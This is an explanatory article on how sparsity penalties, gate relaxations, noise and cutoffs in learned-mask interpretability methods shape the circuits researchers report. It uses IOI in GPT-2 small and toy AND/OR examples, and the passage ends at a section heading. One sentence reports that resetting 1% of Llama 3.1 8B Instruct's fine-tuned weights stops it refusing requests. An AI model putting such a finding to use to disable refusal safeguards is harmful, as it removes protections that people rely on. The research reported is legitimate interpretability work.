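# How regularization choices in mask-based interpretability methods shape the circuits and explanations researchers report

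## What is a learned mask, and what does a circuit found with one claim?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Much of this work looks for circuits. A circuit is a subset of the parts that, according to the researchers who report it, produces one particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. A common way to find a circuit is to train a mask, which is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, called gates, with one for each part. A gate of 1 keeps the part and a gate of 0 removes it. The researcher leaves the network's weights unchanged and trains only the gates, using a loss that rises when the behaviour degrades and when more parts are kept. The parts that remain after training make up the circuit.

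Researchers have to decide how heavily to penalize circuit size, how to make an on/off switch trainable, and how much randomness to add in training. The parts that survive depend on these choices as well as on the network, and nobody can tell from a finished circuit diagram whether a given part is there because of the network or because of the choices.

### Components, edges and ablation

A transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a stack of layers. Each layer holds attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. All of them add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, and later parts read from that sum. Each part's input is therefore the embedded text plus the outputs of everything before it. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge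 Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) uses this to treat the network as a graph, in which an edge carries one part's output to a later part's input. A component is anything in the graph that a mask can keep or remove, whether a head, a neuron or an edge. The number of edges grows with the square of the number of parts, and CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, has about 3.9 million edges.

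When researchers remove a component, later parts of the model still need an input from it. They therefore ablate the component, which means replacing its output with a value that carries no useful information about the task. The simplest replacement is zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) objected in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is arbitrary and that later parts may rely on a component's average output as a kind of constant, so they used that average instead (mean ablation). Bhaskar and colleagues use interchange ablation, replacing the output with the one the component gives on a slightly altered input that has a different correct answer.

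The study by Wang and colleagues also supplied the field's standard test case, indirect object identification (IOI). They studied it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, the average difference is 3.56, and the model prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This keeps information about the sentence structure but removes the information that one name occurs twice.

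"Interpretability in the Wild" describes its circuit of 26 attention heads, grouped into seven classes, as a three-step algorithm. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this signal to turn attention away from "John". A last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output.

### The search for a small subset

Wang and colleagues found these heads by hand, working backwards from the output. A learned mask turns the same search into an optimisation problem. Write M for the full model, C for a candidate circuit with everything outside it ablated, |C| for the number of components in C, and D for a measure of how far two models' outputs differ. The search is for the C that minimises

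D(M, C) + λ · |C|

or, in words, the mismatch with the full model plus λ times the size of the circuit. The number λ, the penalty strength, works as a price. If λ is 0.01, a component earns its place only when removing it would raise the mismatch by more than 0.01. Some methods fix the size instead. Bhaskar and colleagues minimise the mismatch subject to a target sparsity, meaning a share of components to remove. That does away with the choice of a price but leaves the researcher to choose a size.

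Nobody can solve this problem by trying every subset, because GPT-2 small has 144 heads and a mask over heads alone has 2^144 possible states, about 2 × 10^43. Judging the heads one at a time is risky because their effects interact. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which they named backup name movers, compensated. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, lowers the loss by changing many numbers slightly at each step, but a gate that can only be 0 or 1 can't be changed slightly.

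The solution is a relaxation, which replaces the on/off gate with a continuous one. In Bhaskar and colleagues' version, a gate at 0.7 passes on 70% of a component's real output mixed with 30% of its replacement. A small change in the gate then makes a small change in the loss, so gradient descent can adjust all the gates together. Relaxations differ in their formulas and in how much noise they add. After training, thresholding sets each gate to on or off, often with a cutoff of 0.5, so the final circuit is a rounded solution to the relaxed problem rather than a direct solution to the original one.

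### Where, how many, and what algorithm

A circuit paper usually makes three claims that rest on different evidence. It locates the behaviour in particular components, gives the number of components the behaviour needs, and describes the algorithm those components carry out. For IOI, Wang and colleagues name the heads, count 26 of them, and set out the algorithm's three steps.

A trained mask shows only where a circuit's components are and how many there are. Working out what algorithm they carry out takes further work. For instance, to show that name mover heads copy names, Wang and colleagues passed name tokens through those heads' weights and checked whether the same name was among the top five outputs. It was in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

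Changing the settings most directly changes the number of components, since λ or the target sparsity largely determines it. It can also change where those components are. In a toy example from Wang and colleagues, a model contains two identical sub-circuits running in parallel, each of which reproduces the behaviour perfectly on its own. The objective above improves by the same amount whichever one is dropped.

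Mask training leaves the weights frozen, so it doesn't change the algorithm the network runs, but it can change the algorithm researchers report, since they infer it from the components the mask keeps. An account of IOI based on a mask without the backup heads would describe a simpler and more fragile mechanism than GPT-2 small has. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that a method that returns one circuit per task assumes the task has one mechanism, without checking whether the model processes all the examples in the same way.

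### Faithfulness and overlap

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything else is ablated. The IOI circuit has an average logit difference of 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56. Other studies report the divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's, where lower is better, or rescale the score so that 0 stands for a fully ablated model and 1 for the full model.

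High faithfulness is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive version that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the right answer. The naive circuit's score was closer to the full model's, with a gap of only 0.1, but it was less complete, because the two scores diverged once they removed further heads from both circuit and model. Their own 26-head circuit also failed the hardest form of this test, in which a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original score. Bhaskar and colleagues also warn that a circuit with perfect faithfulness can still misrepresent the model's computation.

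Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits by intersection over union (IoU, also known as the Jaccard index), which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Bhaskar and colleagues looked for circuits in CodeLlama-13B for evaluating true/false expressions, once with a plain instruction and once with worked examples in the prompt. The circuits had 1,041 and 1,464 edges and shared 653, so the IoU is 653/1,852, or about 0.35. Dividing by the size of the smaller circuit instead gives 653/1,041, or 62.7%, which is the figure Bhaskar and colleagues report. This ratio measures nestedness, the degree to which the smaller circuit sits inside the larger one. The same two circuits can therefore be described as mostly shared or about one-third shared, depending on the measure. Both figures are far above chance, since two random sets of edges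 of these sizes would share less than one edge on average.

### From compression to circuits

The technique began as a way to make networks smaller. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) pruned networks during training to make them faster and reduce overfitting. Their loss added λ times the number of non-zero parameters, a count known as the L0 norm. To make this loss trainable, they attached a random gate to each parameter or group of parameters and introduced the hard concrete gate, which can be exactly 0 or exactly 1 and still be trained. Most later work on masks borrows from this design.

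Interpretability researchers soon saw another use for it. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, put such gates on the heads of a translation model and removed 38 of the 48 in its encoder, which lowered its score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 0.15 points. The heads with recognisable linguistic roles were removed last. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, applied masks to input words and hidden states instead, and identified a problem that affects every kind of mask. In their example, a model determines whether a list contains more 8s than 1s. The smallest part of the list that yields the same answer is a single 8, although the model must have counted both digits. Being able to remove a part without changing the answer therefore doesn't show that the model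 ignored it. Their solution was to predict the mask from the model's hidden states, so that a word is removed only if those states already contain the information that it is dispensable.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, masked individual weights in several types of frozen network. One network had to add two separate pairs of numbers. The masks for the two additions shared few weights, and deleting the weights for one addition left the other largely intact, so the network had apparently learned addition twice. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, applied hard concrete masks to the language model BERT. They made a claim about location: the weights kept for part-of-speech tagging were in lower layers than those kept for recognising names of people and places. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with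 Differentiable Masking* (2021) used masks to search for the smallest set of neurons that, when altered, would change a model's prediction, for example from a wrong verb form to the right one.

By 2023, researchers were applying the method to larger models. In *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023) searched LLaMA-13B for the components that fetch a variable's value in simple arithmetic. Their mask selected nine heads and one MLP out of 1,640 heads and MLPs. That count depends partly on their choice of λ. They tried several values and settled on one that gave roughly the smallest set that still passed their tests.

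Bhaskar and colleagues then introduced Edge Pruning, which masks the edges between heads and MLPs instead of the components themselves. On IOI, their circuit was as faithful as one from ACDC, an earlier method that tests edges one by one, and had 2.65 times fewer edges.

### Learned masks in 2026

Researchers now mask many different parts of a model. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) trains masks over whole blocks, heads, MLPs and single neurons in one run. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* masks the features of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into more readable units. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) starts from models whose weights are mostly zero and prunes them further to isolate a small circuit for each task.

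IOI is still used as a benchmark task, including in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) took first place with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method drops the size penalty. Instead, it draws a random circuit size at each training step and learns a single ranking of components that has to work at every size. Arora and colleagues justify this partly on the grounds that earlier mask methods need heavy tuning. They also apply their masks to the weight changes from fine-tuning, and report that resetting 1% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their earlier values is enough to stop it refusing requests.

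Several studies from 2026 use masks to study something else. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered a model's hidden state at one of ten positions and asked the model which one. They trained masks to select the heads that govern whether the model reports a change at all. Each mask selects exactly 32 heads, a size they chose on validation data, so the number of heads is an input to the search. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses gates on every head to find the ones responsible for a model's tendency to favor material already in its prompt.

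Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, trained a separate mask for each combination of fact and question format, and concluded that models store the same fact in different places for different formats. In one representative experiment, zeroing the selected components cut accuracy on the target fact and format by 29% to 89%, and by no more than 8% elsewhere. They barred each mask from reusing components that an earlier mask had selected. That rule would create some of the separation by itself, but they found the masks almost disjoint without it too.

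*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) prunes a transformer with learned edge masks, then translates what is left into a program in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The program can therefore describe only the edges that the mask kept.

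## How do the penalty, the relaxation and the noise enter the training?

The simplest mask has one component with one gate, z. Let the mismatch with the full model be (1 − z)², which is 0 when the gate is fully open and 1 when it is shut. An L1 penalty charges for the gate's value, so the training loss is

(1 − z)² + λz

The loss is lowest where its slope, −2(1 − z) + λ, equals zero, which gives z = 1 − λ/2. Any λ above zero pulls the gate below 1, even though the component is as useful as before. At λ = 0.9 the gate settles at 0.55, and it doesn't reach 0 until λ = 2.

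An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for any gate that isn't zero, whatever its value. A half-open gate is then penalized as much as a fully open one and matches the model less well, so the best gate value is either 1 or 0. Keeping the component adds λ to the loss and removing it adds 1, so it stays at full strength as long as λ is below 1. Louizos and colleagues draw the same contrast for a network's weights, where L1 produces zeros by shrinking the values and L0 doesn't shrink them.

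### The gap between the trained and the final circuit

Shrinkage matters because the researcher eventually rounds the gates. At λ = 0.9, the trained gate is 0.55 and the mismatch is 0.20. Rounding with a cutoff of 0.5 sets the gate to 1 and reduces the mismatch to 0. At λ = 1.1, the trained gate is 0.45 and the mismatch is 0.30, but rounding removes the component and raises the mismatch to 1. A small difference between the trained gates therefore determines whether the final circuit includes the component. The cutoff matters as much as λ, since a cutoff of 0.2 would keep the component until λ reached 1.6.

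With two components, the rounded circuit can fail completely. Suppose either component is enough on its own, so that the mismatch is (1 − z₁ − z₂)² when the gates add up to less than 1, and 0 otherwise. If λ is 0.2 and both gates start at 1, an L1 penalty lowers them together to 0.45 each, for a total of 0.9. The trained mask works well, with a mismatch of 0.01, but a cutoff of 0.5 then removes both components and leaves a circuit that does nothing. An L0 penalty with the same λ would have kept exactly one of them. Real models contain overlapping components, such as the name movers in GPT-2 small and the backups that take over from them.

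One remedy is to penalize intermediate mask values. *S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027) adds a term proportional to v(1 − v) for each mask value v, which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at one half. In the one-gate example, adding z(1 − z) to the L1 loss cancels the quadratic term and leaves the linear loss 1 − (1 − λ)z. The gate then goes to 1 if λ is below 1 and to 0 if it is above, exactly as under L0. With half that weight, the gate stays at 1 only up to λ = 0.5 and shrinks as λ increases further, so the weight of the extra term is another hyperparameter to choose.

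### The hard concrete gate

The L0 penalty avoids shrinkage, but a count has no slope for gradient descent to follow. Louizos and colleagues therefore charge each of their random gates for the probability that it isn't zero, which does change smoothly. Each gate has one trainable score, log α. At every training step the gate takes its value in four moves:

1. Draw u at random between 0 and 1 and compute the noise, log u − log(1 − u), which is symmetric around 0.
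2. Add the score, divide by the temperature β, and apply a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The result, s, lies between 0 and 1.
3. Stretch the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 by computing 1.2s − 0.1.
4. Clip anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The result is z.

The stretch allows exact zeros and ones, which the sigmoid alone approaches but never reaches. Every s below 1/12 becomes a gate of exactly 0, and every s above 11/12 becomes a gate of exactly 1.

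The probability follows from the same steps. The gate is non-zero when s exceeds 1/12, which happens when (noise + log α)/β exceeds −log 11. For this kind of noise, the chance of exceeding −x is sigmoid(x), so

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α + β log 11)

Louizos and colleagues write the probability that a gate is nonzero as sigmoid(log α − β log(−γ/ζ)), where γ and ζ are general limits that replace −0.1 and 1.1. Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, computes the same offset, β log(−γ/ζ). The penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities over all gates.

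At the temperature Louizos and colleagues used, β = 2/3, a gate with log α = 0 is non-zero with probability sigmoid(β log 11) ≈ sigmoid(1.60), or 0.83. By symmetry, it is exactly 1 with probability 0.17, so it is strictly between 0 and 1 about 66% of the time. Captum starts its scores close to 0, so these figures describe a mask at its first training step. Most components are then partly on, and the penalty counts each component as 0.83 rather than half.

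A clipped gate has zero slope, so without noise a gate that reached 0 could never reopen. Random draws occasionally move it back between 0 and 1, and averaging over them smooths the sharp corners of the clipping into a curve. The noise also makes the penalty behave like L0. In the one-gate example, no single value of z gives a loss below the smaller of λ and 1, so no random mixture of values can have an expected loss below it either, and the expected loss is lowest when the gate is certain to be open or certain to be shut. The penalty's gradient also shrinks as a gate becomes certain. The slope of the probability falls from 0.14 at log α = 0 to about 0.001 at log α = 5.

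Noise also makes the gradient vary slightly from one draw of the gates to the next. Averaging over several draws reduces this variance but takes more computation. Louizos and colleagues used one draw per batch of data and accepted the extra variance.

### Two meanings of "temperature 2/3"

Bhaskar and colleagues build Edge Pruning on the same gate and also report a temperature of 2/3, but their formula is different. Louizos and colleagues divide the noise and the score together by 2/3. The Edge Pruning paper multiplies the noise alone by 2/3:

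s = sigmoid(⅔ · noise + log α)

Arora and colleagues, who reimplemented the method from its description and code, also print a formula that applies the factor only to the noise. The first version multiplies the noise by 1.5 and the second multiplies it by 2/3. In the second version, the probability of a non-zero gate is sigmoid(1.5 · (log α + log 11)). At log α = 0 this is 0.97, and the gate is strictly between 0 and 1 about 95% of the time. The table shows how often a gate takes each kind of value under the two formulas.

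| Score log α | Noise and score divided by 2/3: zero / between / one | Noise alone multiplied by 2/3: zero / between / one |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 80% / 19% / 1% | 71% / 29% / under 0.1% |
| 0 | 17% / 66% / 17% | 3% / 95% / 3% |
| 3 | 1% / 19% / 80% | under 0.1% / 29% / 71% |

Lowering the temperature has opposite effects in the Louizos and colleagues formula and the Edge Pruning formula. For a gate with log α = 0 and a temperature near 0, the first gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the second removes the noise and always gives 0.5. Readers can't tell which formula a study used if it reports only "hard concrete gates, temperature 2/3".

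A similar ambiguity arises at the end of training, when the researcher wants one fixed value per gate. Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and compute sigmoid(log α), without dividing log α by β, then stretch and clip as before. PolicyEngine's *L0 Regularization*, an implementation written for survey statistics, keeps the division. A gate with log α = −2 ends at 0.04 under the first rule and at exactly 0 under the second. With a cutoff of 0.5, both rules keep the same gates, because both cross 0.5 at log α = 0. But if a study keeps every gate above zero, the two rules would give different circuits from the same trained mask.

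### Gaussian gates and the reach of the penalty

Any continuous noise could replace the logistic noise, as long as there is a formula for the probability that the gate falls below zero before clipping. Gaussian stochastic gates use the simplest choice, normally distributed noise. The gate is μ plus zero-mean noise with standard deviation σ, clipped to the range 0 to 1. It is non-zero with probability Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With μ and σ both at 0.5, the gate is non-zero with probability 0.84 and lies strictly between 0 and 1 about 68% of the time, much like a hard concrete gate at its midpoint.

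The difference matters when a gate has to end up either open or closed. A bell curve has one peak, so it can't concentrate its weight at both 0 and 1, which is why Louizos and colleagues preferred the concrete distribution. With σ = 0.5, a gate with μ = 1 is still partly closed in half of all draws. In *Effective Neural Network L0 Regularization With BinMask*, Jia and Rinard (2023) object that such gates stay continuous throughout training, whereas the final selection is all or nothing. In their experiments, the gate probabilities didn't converge.

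The Gaussian formula also shows most clearly that the noise scale σ determines which gates the penalty can move. The penalty's gradient with respect to μ is λ times the slope of Φ(μ/σ). For a gate at μ = 1, this slope is about 0.11 when σ is 0.5. When σ is 0.1, it is practically zero, because the noise almost never brings the gate down to 0, and small changes in μ don't alter that. With so little noise, even a tenfold increase in λ would leave an open gate where it is.

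### Gates without noise

Other methods use no randomness and sharpen the gate gradually. In the version of differentiable binary masking (DBM) that Arora and colleagues use as a baseline, each gate is sigmoid(score/τ), with an L1 penalty, and the temperature τ falls from 50 to 0.1 during training. A score of 1 gives a gate of 0.505 at τ = 50, 0.73 at τ = 1 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.1. Early in training, every component therefore runs at roughly half strength, whatever its score. Late in training, a gate whose score is 1 responds over 5,000 times less to a small change in score than a gate whose score is 0, so it is practically frozen. The cooling schedule therefore determines how long components can still switch between being kept and being removed.

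Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the shrinkage L1 causes. A sigmoid can produce 0.55 at any temperature, and at τ = 0.1 it does so at a score of 0.02, so the loss is still lowest at the same half-open gate. But that gate is harder for training to settle on. At τ = 0.1, only scores between −0.22 and 0.22 give gates between 0.1 and 0.9, and a single optimiser step at the learning rate Arora and colleagues use, 0.3, can cross most of that range. DBM's gates are therefore near-binary partly because of the step size.

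Savarese, Silva and Maire, in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, developed nearly the same method for compressing networks, with a sigmoid that gets steeper during training. The documentation of NeuroSurgeon, a library that implements the method for masks, describes it as a deterministic approximation to the L0 penalty, in contrast to the random hard concrete gate. The approximation holds once every gate is close to 0 or 1, because the sum of the gates' values is then close to the number of open gates. This is the case at the end of training, but for most of the run the penalty is an ordinary L1 penalty.

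Straight-through estimators instead use a hard gate from the first step. The gate is 1 if its score is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. This step function has no useful slope, so the backward pass uses a substitute. In BinMask, Jia and Rinard treat the step as if it passed the score through unchanged. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* uses the slope of a sigmoid, so that scores near 0 move most, and lists the sigmoid's width among its tuned settings. Because the gates are only ever 0 or 1, L1 and L0 are equal, so there is no shrinkage, and the model in training is already a rounded circuit. However, the gradient is biased because it belongs to a function that the model isn't computing.

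With hard gates, the result depends on when training stops, because a score near zero can flip its gate at any step. When selecting input features, Jia and Rinard therefore track a running average of each gate and keep the features whose gates average at least 0.5. The result also depends on the scores' starting values. Their scores start at 0.3 by default, and with a learning rate of 0.001 a gate needs roughly 300 steps to close. On small datasets, the network had overfitted by then and its gradients no longer carried useful information about the inputs, so they lowered the starting value to 0.02.

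### A ranking in place of a penalty

Matryoshka Attribution, which has no size penalty, gives each component a score, starting at 0, and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a budget k at random between 1 and one less than the number of components.
2. Find the single number c for which the gates sigmoid(score + c) add up to k, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.
3. Run the model with these gates, compute the task loss, and update the scores.

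Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. For a budget of 1, c is about −1.11 and the gates are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. For a budget of 2, c is about 1.11 and the gates are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every gate rises with the budget and their order never changes, so one training run gives nested circuits of every size.

The gates must add up to k, so opening one means closing others slightly, and this competition replaces the penalty. Arora and colleagues derive the gradient and show that a component's score rises only if restoring that component lowers the loss by more than a weighted average over all components, with those near the current boundary weighted most heavily. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because c shifts to compensate, so the scores rank the components but give no natural cutoff.

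The researcher still decides which circuit sizes to emphasise by choosing the distribution of k. For the 157 nodes of GPT-2 small (144 heads, 12 MLPs and the input), a uniform draw gives a k of 16 or fewer in about 10% of steps. A log-uniform draw, which Arora and colleagues also test, does so in about 55%. Here too, the gates are soft in training and hard in evaluation, where the top k components are fully on and the rest fully off. The optimiser also affects the result. Adam, the usual choice, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant ε. Arora and colleagues show that the first update keeps only the sign of each component's effect if ε is tiny, but keeps the magnitude if ε is large. They raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 0.01 when masking individual neurons.

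### What λ is the price of

For methods that keep a penalty, the value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing how the study measures the mismatch and adds up the gates. λ is expressed in the units of the mismatch, which differ between a logit difference and a divergence between probability distributions. Arora and colleagues' version of DBM shows the effect of adding up the gates differently. It applies a default weight of 6 to the average gate value, which works out to 0.038 per node for the 157 nodes of GPT-2 small but 0.006 per node for the 1,057 nodes of Llama 3.1 8B.

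The penalty can also differ between components. When one gate switches a whole group of weights, Louizos and colleagues multiply its penalty by the size of the group. They pruned a small digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, where a gate on an input controls 300 weights, a gate in the first hidden layer 100, and a gate in the second only 10. With one λ throughout, training kept 219 inputs, 214 neurons in the first hidden layer and all 100 in the second. With a separate λ for each layer, it kept 266, 88 and 33, and the test error rose from 1.4% to 1.8%. Neurons in the second hidden layer had the smallest penalty in the first result, so their survival doesn't show that the network needs all of them. Anyone who masks attention heads and MLP blocks together must also choose how to weight their penalties, since an MLP block holds far more weights than a head.

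### Aiming for a size

Finding the λ that gives a circuit of a particular size takes trial and error. Bhaskar and colleagues let the training find the price instead. If r is the share of edges currently removed and t is the target, they add

λ₁(t − r) + λ₂(t − r)²

to the loss. The two λs are Lagrange multipliers, which are prices that adjust until a constraint holds. Gradient descent changes the gates to lower the loss, while gradient ascent changes the multipliers to raise it. As long as r is below t, λ₁ grows and so does the pressure to remove edges. If r overshoots, λ₁ falls again. The total pull towards removing edges is λ₁ + 2λ₂(t − r). Without the first term it would fade to nothing as r neared t, and pruning would stall a little short of the target. Bhaskar and colleagues give this as the reason for including λ₁, which lets the sparsity shoot past the target. For GPT-2 they also raise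 t gradually from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps.

Runs usually end slightly below the target sparsity t. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore advise setting t above 1, and used values up to 1.1 for GPT-2 and 1.2 for CodeLlama-13B. The fraction of edges removed, r, cannot exceed 1, so the gap t − r never closes and the penalty keeps favoring the removal of more edges. They note that t is then "only a number" and not a true target. The size of the final circuit then also depends on the learning rates and the number of steps, because the multipliers are still growing when training stops. In a test on a small transformer compiled from a list-reversing program, they found it easy to prune too little or too much, and solved the problem by training for 6,000 steps.

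Edge masks alone had trouble reaching high sparsity. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, counting each later head's query, key and value inputs separately, so removing the head means closing 409 gates. Bhaskar and colleagues added a second set of masks with one gate per node, and multiplied each edge's gate by the gate of the node it starts from. An edge is then open only if both gates are open, and a single node gate can close all 409 edges. The multiplication also widens the gap between training and the final circuit. If both gates are at 0.6, the edge carries 36% of its signal during training, but all of it afterwards if the cutoff for each gate is 0.5.

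They average all the trained mask values and search for the cutoff that keeps that fraction of them, rather than fixing the cutoff at 0.5. If the average is 0.03, they keep the top 3%. The resulting cutoffs usually lay between 0.2 and 0.8. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* instead searches after training for the circuit size that exactly reaches a chosen task loss. That size sometimes differs substantially from the one the training produced. Under either rule, a step outside the loss function sets the reported number of components, and λ or t influences it only indirectly.

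The following table lists the choices that a complete mask experiment has to make.

| Setting | What it affects | Values or options |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of masking | What can be removed separately | Weights, neurons, heads, edges; one set of masks or two |
| Ablation value | What a closed gate lets through | Zero, average, value on another input |
| Mismatch measure | The units of λ | Output divergence, logit difference, task loss |
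| Form of size control | Whether open gates shrink | L1, L0, target sparsity, random budget |
| Strength of size control | Circuit size | λ; target t, up to 1.2 in Edge Pruning; distribution of k |
| Price per component | Which kinds of component survive | Sum or average over gates; equal prices or prices by group size |
| Relaxation | How gradients reach the gates | Hard concrete, Gaussian, cooled sigmoid, straight-through, sigmoid top-k |
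| Temperature and its schedule | How sharp gates are, and when they freeze | 2/3 throughout (hard concrete); 50 falling to 0.1 (DBM) |
| Stretch limits | How often gates are exactly 0 or 1 | −0.1 and 1.1 |
| Noise scale and number of draws | Which gates the penalty can reach; gradient variance | σ for Gaussian gates; one draw per batch |
| Penalty on half-open gates | How far gates move towards 0 or 1 | None, or a weight on v(1 − v) |
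| Starting scores | How long components take to close | About 0 (Captum); 0.3 or 0.02 (BinMask) |
| Optimiser and learning rates | Whether the size of an effect counts; how fast prices rise | Adam's ε of 10⁻⁸ or 0.01; separate rates for gates and multipliers |
| Training length and warm-up | Final size when the pressure keeps growing | 3,000 steps, with t rising for 2,500 (Edge Pruning on GPT-2) |
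| Final gate formula | Which gates end at exactly 0 | With or without division by the temperature |
| Cutoff rule | The final list of components | Fixed at 0.5, matched to the average gate, matched to a task loss |
| Seed | Starting scores, noise and data order | One run or several |

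## What does a stronger sparsity penalty remove from the circuit?

A model with two parts can show what a penalty on circuit size removes. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false findings in interpretability research, parts A and B both copy an input X, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The output is A OR B, so it is 1 if either part is 1. A removed part outputs 0. A circuit with only A or only B gives the right output on every input. With neither part, the output is always 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1, so the average error is p.

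The sparsity penalty adds λ to the loss for each part the circuit keeps. Keeping both parts gives a loss of 2λ, keeping one gives λ, and keeping neither gives p from errors. For any λ between 0 and p, the best circuit therefore keeps just one copy. Even a tiny λ removes the second copy, because that copy adds nothing while the other is working. The two one-part circuits have the same loss, so the choice of copy is arbitrary.

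If the output is A AND B instead, neither part is useful without the other. A circuit with only A always outputs 0, just like the empty circuit, but its sparsity penalty is λ higher.

| Circuit | Total cost, A OR B | Total cost, A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 2λ | 2λ |
| One part | λ | p + λ |
| Neither part | p | p |

The AND mechanism therefore stays whole while λ is below p/2 and disappears completely above that. Suppose a model contains one AND mechanism and one OR mechanism, with p = 0.5 for both. At λ = 0.1, the best circuit has three of the four parts, missing only the OR mechanism's spare copy. At λ = 0.3, it has only one part, half of the OR mechanism. The AND mechanism is gone, even though deleting either mechanism entirely causes the same error, 0.5. A researcher who used λ = 0.3 would report one mechanism without a backup, when the model has two mechanisms, one of them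 with a backup.

By the same arithmetic, a mechanism that needs all n of its parts survives only while λ is below p/n, where p is the share of inputs on which the mechanism matters. A two-part AND mechanism that matters for 4% of inputs disappears at λ = 0.02. If the n parts are interchangeable copies, one of them survives until λ reaches p. Raising λ therefore removes spare copies first, and is then most likely to remove mechanisms that matter for few inputs or need many parts.

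### Where gradient descent ends up

Those thresholds describe the best circuit, which training may not find. Let a and b be the probabilities that the gates of A and B are open. For the OR mechanism, the expected loss is

p(1 − a)(1 − b) + λ(a + b)

With p = 0.5, λ = 0.3 and both gates open at the start, a and b fall together to 0.4, where the penalty balances the benefit of keeping a gate open. This balance is unstable. If a is slightly above b, A becomes more reliable, which makes B less useful, and training moves towards a = 1 and b = 0. A small difference in starting values or in one batch of data can therefore determine which copy a paper describes.

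For the AND mechanism, the expected loss is p(1 − ab) + λ(a + b), and the gates' starting values can determine whether the mechanism stays in the circuit. At λ = 0.3, the empty circuit has the lowest loss, 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the circuit with both parts. But if both gates start at 0.9, opening either one further lowers the error at a rate of 0.45, which exceeds the penalty of 0.3, so both end fully open. If they start at 0.5, the rate is only 0.25, so both close. Gates that start at the same value open if that value is above λ/p, which is 0.6 here, and close if it is below.

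The OR tie also occurs without masks, in an easier optimisation problem, so the difficulty of mask training can't be the whole explanation. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which records a model's activations and predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components by linear regression, with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. But if components A and B always have the same activation, the quality of the prediction depends only on the sum of their coefficients, and so does the penalty as long as neither coefficient is negative. Giving all the weight to A, all of it to B or half to each is then equally good. Yin and colleagues also note that their penalty filters out weak dependencies, whether these reflect real but small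 effects or components missing from the regression.

### Why the smallest circuit isn't unique

Without a sparsity penalty, three circuits in the OR example have no error: A alone, B alone, and both together. A penalty that favors the smallest circuit rules out the pair and leaves the other two. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that it can't narrow the choice further, because swapping the labels A and B leaves the model unchanged, so any rule that treats the two parts alike must score them equally.

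Harder tests, in which the researcher also sets single parts by hand, can show which circuit is correct. When B is forced to 1, the full model outputs 1 whatever X is. A circuit with only A doesn't include B, so the change doesn't affect it, and it gives the wrong output when X is 0. The paper proves that with such tests included, only the circuit with both parts has no error.

That proof includes no size penalty, and adding one can undo the result. Suppose p = 0.5, 60% of the tests are ordinary runs, and 10% go to each of the four interventions (setting A or B to 0 or 1). The circuit with only A fails when B is set to 1 and X is 0, and when A is set to 0 and X is 1, since B would still carry the signal in the full model. Each failure adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the average error, so adding B to the circuit lowers the error by 0.1. Once λ exceeds 0.1, the best circuit again has only one part,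 and A alone ties with B alone.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small

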